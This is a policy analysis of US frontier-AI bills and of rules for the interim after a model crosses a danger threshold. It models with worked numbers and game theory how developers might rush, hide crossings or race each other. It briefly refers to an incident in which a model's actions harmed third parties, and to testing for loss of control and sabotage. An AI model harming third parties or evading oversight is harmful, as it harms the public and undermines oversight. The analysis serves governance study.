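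If a developer needs approval to release a model, a regulator's silence keeps the model off the market instead of allowing its release. The developer has to persuade the regulator to say yes, which is the normal burden of proof for a safety case. This suits the interim period much better than a power to stop imminent dangers. The drawback is that a small or poorly funded agency could hold up harmless models for months. A deadline for the regulator would help, provided that missing it sent the decision to someone else instead of approving the model automatically.

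The licence applies to release, so it would leave training and internal use to other rules. A company waiting for approval could meanwhile use the model to build its successor. MONITOR's power to block dangerous models might cover some of that work, but the approval requirement does not. Licensing also can't begin until the regulator has written its rules and found organisations able to do the verification, so it probably wouldn't help with any model already in an interim period when the bill passed.

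#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering the whole interim period. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

It would also allow CAISI to set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models, such as computing power, and to require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Of the three leading proposals, only this one directly restricts how fast a developer may train stronger models.

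SAFE, as described, would require a model to be tested and meet the standards, but it is not quite a licensing system because the Secretary could block a release and would not have to approve one. A developer could therefore probably release a model that had passed its tests unless the Secretary objected. The final text should make clear whether staff may use a model after the evaluators have finished testing but before they report, because otherwise companies will decide for themselves.

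Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face could seek compensation without relying on a regulator to act.

The bill's largest problem is that most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, they would start in September 2028. At the 2018–2024 growth rate, the effective compute of the best model rises about 200-fold in 18 months. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes these as "targeted" and meant for a "serious and immediate danger". Starting a few simple duties earlier, such as access for evaluators and a ban on undisclosed autonomous research, would be more useful than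 a complete system that arrives several model generations late.

| Proposal | Training during review | Internal use during review | Release during review | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Continues unless the Secretary orders a stop | Continues unless the Secretary orders a stop | Allowed, with a report | The developer proceeds |
| Anthropic's draft | Continues | Continues unless a court orders a stop | Continues unless a court orders a stop | The developer proceeds |
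| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | Continues, without the new model's help | Safety work should be exempt; building the next model waits | Not covered by the wait | The developer proceeds when the time is up |
| MONITOR Act | Not covered by the licence | Not covered by the licence | Waits for approval | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Continues within any limits that CAISI sets | Waits for testing | Waits for testing, and the Secretary may block it | The developer probably proceeds after passing the tests |

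### The political objections

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large AI companies can afford evaluators, auditors and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can, so they might welcome rules that are expensive to follow.

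Sacks's criticism fits Anthropic's October draft better than the November plan. The draft would have let companies pay evaluators who had certified themselves, and would have overridden stricter state laws. A wait before using a much stronger model, by contrast, most disadvantages the company with the strongest models and gives slower rivals time to catch up. FRONTIER also reserves its most expensive duties for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI. Licensing is more open to the criticism, because a newcomer might have to wait in the same queue as OpenAI with far less money to cover its expenses.

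In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff welcomes the biggest developers' support for regulation and argues that legislation is necessary to make independent monitors compulsory for every company. The companies' motives matter less than the bill's terms. A useful test is whether an outsider could use the law to stop the company that proposed it. That would have been hard under Anthropic's draft.

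Industry groups object to the cost and intrusion. When FRONTIER's forerunner appeared, Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice warned that its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets at risk, as the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. FRONTIER partly addresses this by letting developers redact trade secrets from public reports. IVOs would still see the unredacted material because they need it to judge the evidence for themselves, so the regulator would need strict rules on how they store it.

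Federal proposals have moved towards the safety groups' position on state laws. Congressman Jay Obernolte promoted the July version partly as a way to replace a patchwork of state rules with a national standard. It would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft by Senate negotiators would also have overridden state AI laws, in exchange for a legal duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models. The three leading proposals in December would all leave stronger state laws in place. Companies would face less consistent rules, but a state could act if the federal rules turned out to be too weak or started too late.

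Safety groups also asked the Senate in September for binding government standards and for independent examination of models before developers deploy them, internally or externally. As written, SAFE meets both demands. The July version of FRONTIER meets neither in full. Its IVOs can examine a model at any time but don't have to finish before staff start using it.

Testing a model is itself internal use, so a rule requiring a check before internal use, read literally, would prevent a developer from collecting the evidence it needs to pass. Congress could avoid this by allowing safety tests on isolated machines from the first day and requiring the check only before the model acts on company systems or helps with research. The government would then need enough qualified evaluators to test several companies' models at once. Without them, the wait for internal use could become much longer than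 anyone intended, and the companies would have a good argument for repealing the rule.

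## How each rule changes a developer's incentives

A rule for the interim period limits what a developer may do and changes what it gains by working fast, working carefully or keeping quiet. Ideally, the rule would give the developer reason to finish the safety argument quickly and well, declare a crossing promptly, and prepare safeguards early. These aims conflict, mainly because a rule that makes developers lose more from delay also makes them lose more by admitting that a model has crossed a threshold.

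### The cost of delay

The following example is illustrative, and none of its numbers come from a real company. A developer chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into its safety argument. The argument takes 90/*e* days and costs 50*e* million dollars, so doubling the effort halves the time and doubles the bill. Until the argument is finished, the developer must pause, which costs $20 million a day. Its total cost in millions of dollars is

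50*e* + 20 × 90/*e*

The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at *e* = 6. The developer then finishes the argument in 15 days, spending $300 million on it and losing another $300 million to the pause.

Under a milder rule that costs the developer $2 million a day, the cheapest choice is *e* = 1.9, which finishes the safety argument in about 47 days at a total cost of $190 million. If delay costs nothing, the developer saves money by doing as little as possible, and only an expiry date gives it a reason to hurry. With a 60-day expiry, it would choose *e* = 1.5 and spend $75 million, as long as losing its permission would cost more than that.

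Early preparation is also worth more when delay is expensive. Suppose the developer did two-thirds of the work before crossing the threshold, so that the rest takes 30/*e* days. Its later costs would fall by $254 million if delay costs $20 million a day, but by only $80 million if delay costs $2 million a day.

Fifteen days is probably too optimistic. After Anthropic finished its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR took 14 days just to draft its review. If some tests take 45 days no matter how many people work on them, the pause costs at least $900 million and the extra pressure achieves nothing.

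In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that Anthropic worked urgently on its ASL-3 protections, which it could achieve, but lost that urgency when staff turned to the much harder ASL-4 goals. They could either try long shots or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Karnofsky led the move away from the pause promise, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the example supports it. If effort can't shorten a pause, a developer can only avoid the pause by hiding that it crossed the threshold or by changing the rule.

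The cost of a real pause would depend on what the company did with its chips. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $140 million a day, though a company that stopped training could still use much of this capacity to serve customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares that kind of pause with one in which the company uses the freed computing power for safety research. Serving customers makes the pause cheaper, which reduces the pressure on the company to finish the safety argument. Safety research costs the company more but should also improve the argument.

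### The temptation to hide a crossing

A developer that hides a crossing saves the whole $600 million in the example. If someone discovers this one time in ten, the developer expects to pay a tenth of the penalty on average. The penalty must therefore exceed $6 billion to deter it. The same calculation gives a smaller penalty for each of the milder rules:

| Cost of delay | Days to finish | Developer's total cost | Penalty needed to deter hiding |
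|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million a day | 15 | $600 million | $6 billion |
| $2 million a day | 47 | $190 million | $1.9 billion |
| Nothing, with a 60-day expiry | 60 | $75 million | $750 million |
| Nothing, with no expiry | No end | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

Current penalties are far below the $6 billion needed in the first row. A $3 million state fine adds an expected cost of only $300,000. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, reaches $6 billion only for a company with turnover of at least $200 billion. The $1 million daily penalty proposed in the FRONTIER Act would take more than 16 years to reach $6 billion for a single violation.

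A 60-day expiry date still ends the interim period, but it needs only an eighth of the penalty that a full pause needs. The EU could fine a company with $50 billion in turnover up to $1.5 billion, which is enough for the 60-day rule but not for either rule above it. The drawback is that the model stays in use for those 60 days.

Better detection deters concealment as well as larger fines do. If outsiders discovered half of all hidden crossings, a $1.2 billion penalty would be a sufficient deterrent even under a full pause. Evaluators inside the company could therefore do more to deter concealment than a large increase in state fines.

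But a company rarely has to lie to avoid declaring a crossing, because it can interpret unclear results in its own favour. Karnofsky felt pressure to do this at Anthropic under the old pause promise, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. A fine for concealment would do little to reduce that pressure, since it would be hard to prove in court that a plausible judgement was dishonest. Starting the interim period whenever the company can't rule out a crossing would help more.

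Another approach is to reduce the penalty for honesty. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal liability when they disclose risks early. A safe harbour should cover only the disclosure, not any harm the model later causes. Otherwise, a company could escape responsibility for that harm by announcing the danger first.

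### Comparing five rules

The table shows how strongly each rule encourages the four kinds of behaviour, before any remedies.

| Rule | Finish quickly | Finish well | Declare promptly | Prepare early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | Strongly | Weakly, since careful review costs time | Discourages it | Strongly |
| Internal use only | Weakly, if research matters more than sales | Weakly | Discourages it somewhat | Somewhat |
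| Release with provisional safeguards | Not without an expiry date | Not without a reviewer | Discourages it only slightly | Only for the quick safeguards |
| Fixed waiting period | No | Weakly, but removes the pressure to rush | Yes, if a crossing is bound to come out | Weakly |
| Approval by a regulator | Strongly | Strongly, if reviewers are competent | Depends on what triggers the review | Strongly |

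A full pause can weaken the safety argument. If the pause costs $20 million a day, another week of tests costs the company $140 million, and a reviewer on its payroll may well decide to put those tests off.

If a company may only use a model internally until it finishes the safety argument, its incentive to finish depends on why it wants the model. A company that mainly wants to sell the model has a good reason to finish, because it loses a lot under the limit, while one that mainly wants a better research tool loses little and may never finish. It could use the model to build a successor and write a safety argument only for the successor. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends disclosing the abilities, uses, safeguards and governance of internal models. Auditors and regulators could get sensitive details first, and the company could publish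 them after a short delay. Disclosure would expose a company that left its argument unfinished, but it would not force the company to finish.

Releasing a model with provisional safeguards can even give a developer a reason not to finish the safety argument. While the model is on sale, getting the argument accepted adds little to the company's income, but having it rejected could take the model off the market. An expiry date on the provisional release removes the advantage of delaying.

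A developer can't shorten a fixed waiting period by working harder. In the example, a 60-day wait at $20 million a day always costs $1.2 billion. Staff will aim to finish the safety argument on day 60 if it is due by then, and may not write one if it isn't required. But reviewers can ask difficult questions on day 20 without extending the wait. A fixed wait also encourages a company to declare a crossing as soon as it expects others to find out, because the wait then ends sooner. Hiding the crossing altogether is still tempting, unless the wait forbids only a narrow activity and so costs much less.

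Developers may also train models in smaller steps to avoid a wait. If the wait applies to any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one, a developer could train two models in succession, each with three times the effective compute of the one before, and reach a ninefold increase without waiting. Lawmakers could prevent this by setting the threshold relative to the last model that completed a wait.

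Approval is the only one of the five rules under which a better safety argument can itself get a model released sooner. Suppose a review takes 30 days and each day of delay costs the developer $20 million. A rejection then costs at least $600 million, because it leads to a second review. Spending another $200 million on the first argument is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of rejection from 50% to 10%, because that saves at least $240 million on average.

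*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives drug development as an example of an industry that competes intensely but seldom races to the bottom on safety. It attributes this to regulatory approval, liability, and patients and doctors who prefer proven drugs. Customers find the safety of AI harder to judge, so more would depend on the regulator, and a company might concentrate on whatever it knows the regulator checks.

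An approval rule encourages developers to declare promptly that a model has crossed the threshold only if they can't avoid review by staying silent. They can't avoid it if the rule covers every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. If the rule covers only models that developers have declared dangerous, they have the same reason to hide a crossing as they would under a pause.

### What the calculation leaves out

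In the effort example, a safety argument is either finished or unfinished, so a poor argument counts as much as a good one. The example also leaves out several things that affect how a real company behaves.

Reputation can add to a legal penalty. If customers and recruits would punish a company for hiding a crossing, costing it $5 billion, the $6 billion penalty could fall to $1 billion. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's old pause promise had such an effect, because breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and possibly action from regulators. Amodei says he applies a subtler pressure by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, and the pressure works best for practices that recruits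 can see from outside the company.

Problems are more likely to be discovered if staff report them. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for this, but its reports still go to the company. A channel to an outside body would do more to deter senior managers.

Liability should make companies more careful, but a catastrophe could cost far more than any company can pay. Once the harm is enough to bankrupt a company, any further harm adds nothing to its own loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that for many AI companies, the most obvious threat to survival is probably falling behind competitors, while liability for a catastrophe is rare and uncertain. It considers compulsory insurance as a remedy, because insurers could require minimum safeguards without facing the same pressure to develop quickly. Insurers would still have to judge risks that developers find hard to measure.

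The largest omission is harm to other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms fall on third parties, which gives companies too little reason to prevent them. Suppose a model on provisional release exposes the public to expected harm of $20 million a day. Society as a whole would be best off if the developer finished the safety argument in 15 days, but the developer loses nothing by taking longer. A daily fee of $20 million would give it the right incentive to hurry, but also the same incentive to hide the threshold crossing that a full pause creates.

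### When a rival continues

The example also leaves out competitors. Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to pause. Pausing costs a developer $600 million, plus another $500 million in business lost to its rival if it pauses alone. Each pause is worth $400 million to each developer because it lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both. The table shows their gains and losses in millions of dollars, compared with both continuing.

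| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A +200, B +200 | A −700, B +900 |
| A continues | A +900, B −700 | A 0, B 0 |

Developer A does better by continuing whether or not developer B pauses, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue, although each would gain $200 million if they both paused. A rule that binds both developers makes the pause acceptable because neither can lose $700 million by pausing alone or gain $900 million by continuing alone.

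This result depends on how much the companies value the reduction in risk. If each pause is worth less than $300 million to each company, neither wants to pause, even if the other does too. If it is worth more than $1.1 billion, each will pause alone. They only need a rule that binds both if the value is between those two amounts.

Karnofsky doubts that the present race fits this pattern, because some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the table, such a company could value each pause at only $100 million. It would lose $400 million by joining a mutual pause, so it would refuse a voluntary agreement. This is a good objection to relying on voluntary agreements, but it strengthens the case for a law.

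Companies may therefore ask for rules they won't adopt alone. But a company may also favour a rule because it already complies. In June, Amodei called for compulsory testing for risks such as loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic already tests for those risks, so such a law would mostly burden less careful rivals, which may be a good thing. In September, the main sponsors of three state AI laws urged the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). If the companies cooperated without enforcement, each would still be tempted by the +900.

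#### How a marginal-risk clause changes the table

A marginal-risk clause lets a company drop a promise to pause if its rival doesn't show similar care. Suppose A's promise has this clause and A can see at once what B is doing. If B continues, A continues too and both gain nothing. B can no longer gain $900 million at A's expense, so its best choice is to pause and gain $200 million. The clause also makes it safe for A to promise a pause.

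It works much less well if A is slow to notice. If B's $900 million builds up evenly over a 15-day pause, B has gained more than $200 million by the fourth day, so A has about three days to notice.

Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk against competitors could lead companies to weaken their standards together. Williams and Freund point out that an escape clause encourages a company to argue that its model adds little risk even when that is untrue. In the table, A goes from +200 to +900 if it convinces itself that B is careless when B is actually pausing. The company that benefits from the clause shouldn't be the only judge of whether it applies.

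*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model with downloadable weights adds little risk if it only repeats what cheap, accessible tools can already do. It recommends the most intensive checks for models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter ones for models well below it. Comparing a model with what is already available is reasonable for a company far behind the leaders, but risky for two companies near the frontier, because each can claim that its model adds little to the danger the other's already poses. The framework also cautions that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm could follow later.

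### Research on racing and restraint

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a richer version of this problem. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety improves at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. There are three possible results:

- When the danger is low, racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
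- In a middle range, the firms may settle into either racing or restraint.
- When the danger is high, restraint is stable and all-out racing is not.

In the middle range, a firm can hold back because it expects its rival to hold back too, but to start racing if the firm races. This supports the idea that conditional promises can work, and contradicts the simplest reading of the two-developer table, in which each firm chooses once and can't respond to the other's choice.

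Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can keep new models hidden for a fixed time, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. In much of the middle range, restraint fails once that time exceeds a certain limit. They suggest embedded evaluators such as METR as a remedy. The firms in their model care only about their own profits, and concern for the public would make restraint easier.

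Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about companies acting alone. In the model, three companies progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint profits, it takes 69 months and the risk is 6%. If only one company slows to the common pace, the others slow down somewhat and the risk falls to 57%, just over a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

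In this model, a company that speeds up improves its own chance of winning the market but counts only a third of the danger it adds. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger 33 times as much as the common rule requires. Gan concludes that the White House accord won't slow the race, because audits don't change this incentive.

These numbers depend heavily on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan adjusts the strength of competition until the companies race at the assumed speed. If the risk from racing is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, which is a much smaller improvement in percentage points. If the risk is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race. The finding that a common rule lowers the risk much more than one company's restraint is more believable than any particular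 percentage.

The two models differ on how better safeguards affect speed. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same pace, but they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%. In Fudenberg and Koh's, faster safety progress favours restraint, because a firm that stays within safe limits gives up less growth. The results probably differ mainly because Gan's companies choose one pace for the whole period, while Fudenberg and Koh's can respond to each other. Real companies can respond too, but they don't know exactly where the safe limit is, which is why they need a safety argument. Provisional safeguards could therefore lead companies to speed up somewhat, and regulators shouldn't assume that all of the safety gain will last.

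Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. Publishing would be a poor remedy during the interim period, when the findings might help an attacker. Sharing them with an evaluator would be safer, but each company would keep its lead.

A company that pauses alone may also be tempted to cut corners on safety when it resumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants reacted to their opponent's last move. However, a simplified game is only modest evidence of how a company with lawyers, a board and thousands of staff would behave.

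However, a leader may be able to pause briefly without losing its position. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the leader can pause for about 12 months before its follower overtakes it. That figure largely reflects the model's assumption that catching up takes a year, and rival companies may be much closer than that. Still, a developer with even a two-month lead could take the 15-day pause in the example and stay ahead.

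The size of the winner's advantage also affects whether a developer pauses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can race or agree to a moratorium, and includes how much worse it is to lose the race safely than to win it. In the two-developer table, this corresponds to the $500 million of business that moves to the rival. If customers did not switch, each developer would pause alone once a pause was worth $600 million to it, down from $1.1 billion.

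The five rules, with the evasions to expect and some ways to limit them, are as follows:

| Rule | Main incentive | Likely evasion | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | Finish fast and prepare early | Interpret unclear results as "not crossed" | Start the period when the company can't rule out a crossing, and let embedded evaluators confirm the date |
| Internal use only | Use the model for research while the argument waits | Build a successor and never finish the first argument | Set an expiry date for internal use and report that use to a regulator |
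| Release with provisional safeguards | Put the model on sale and leave the argument unfinished | Ask for one extension after another | Set an expiry date and require outside reviewers to agree to any extension |
| Fixed waiting period | Start the clock early and wait | Train models in small steps, or use unfinished versions | Compare each model with the last one that waited, and require an accepted argument at the end |
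| Approval by a regulator | Write an argument that the regulator will accept | Keep the model internal, or prepare only for known checks | Cover internal use and vary the tests |
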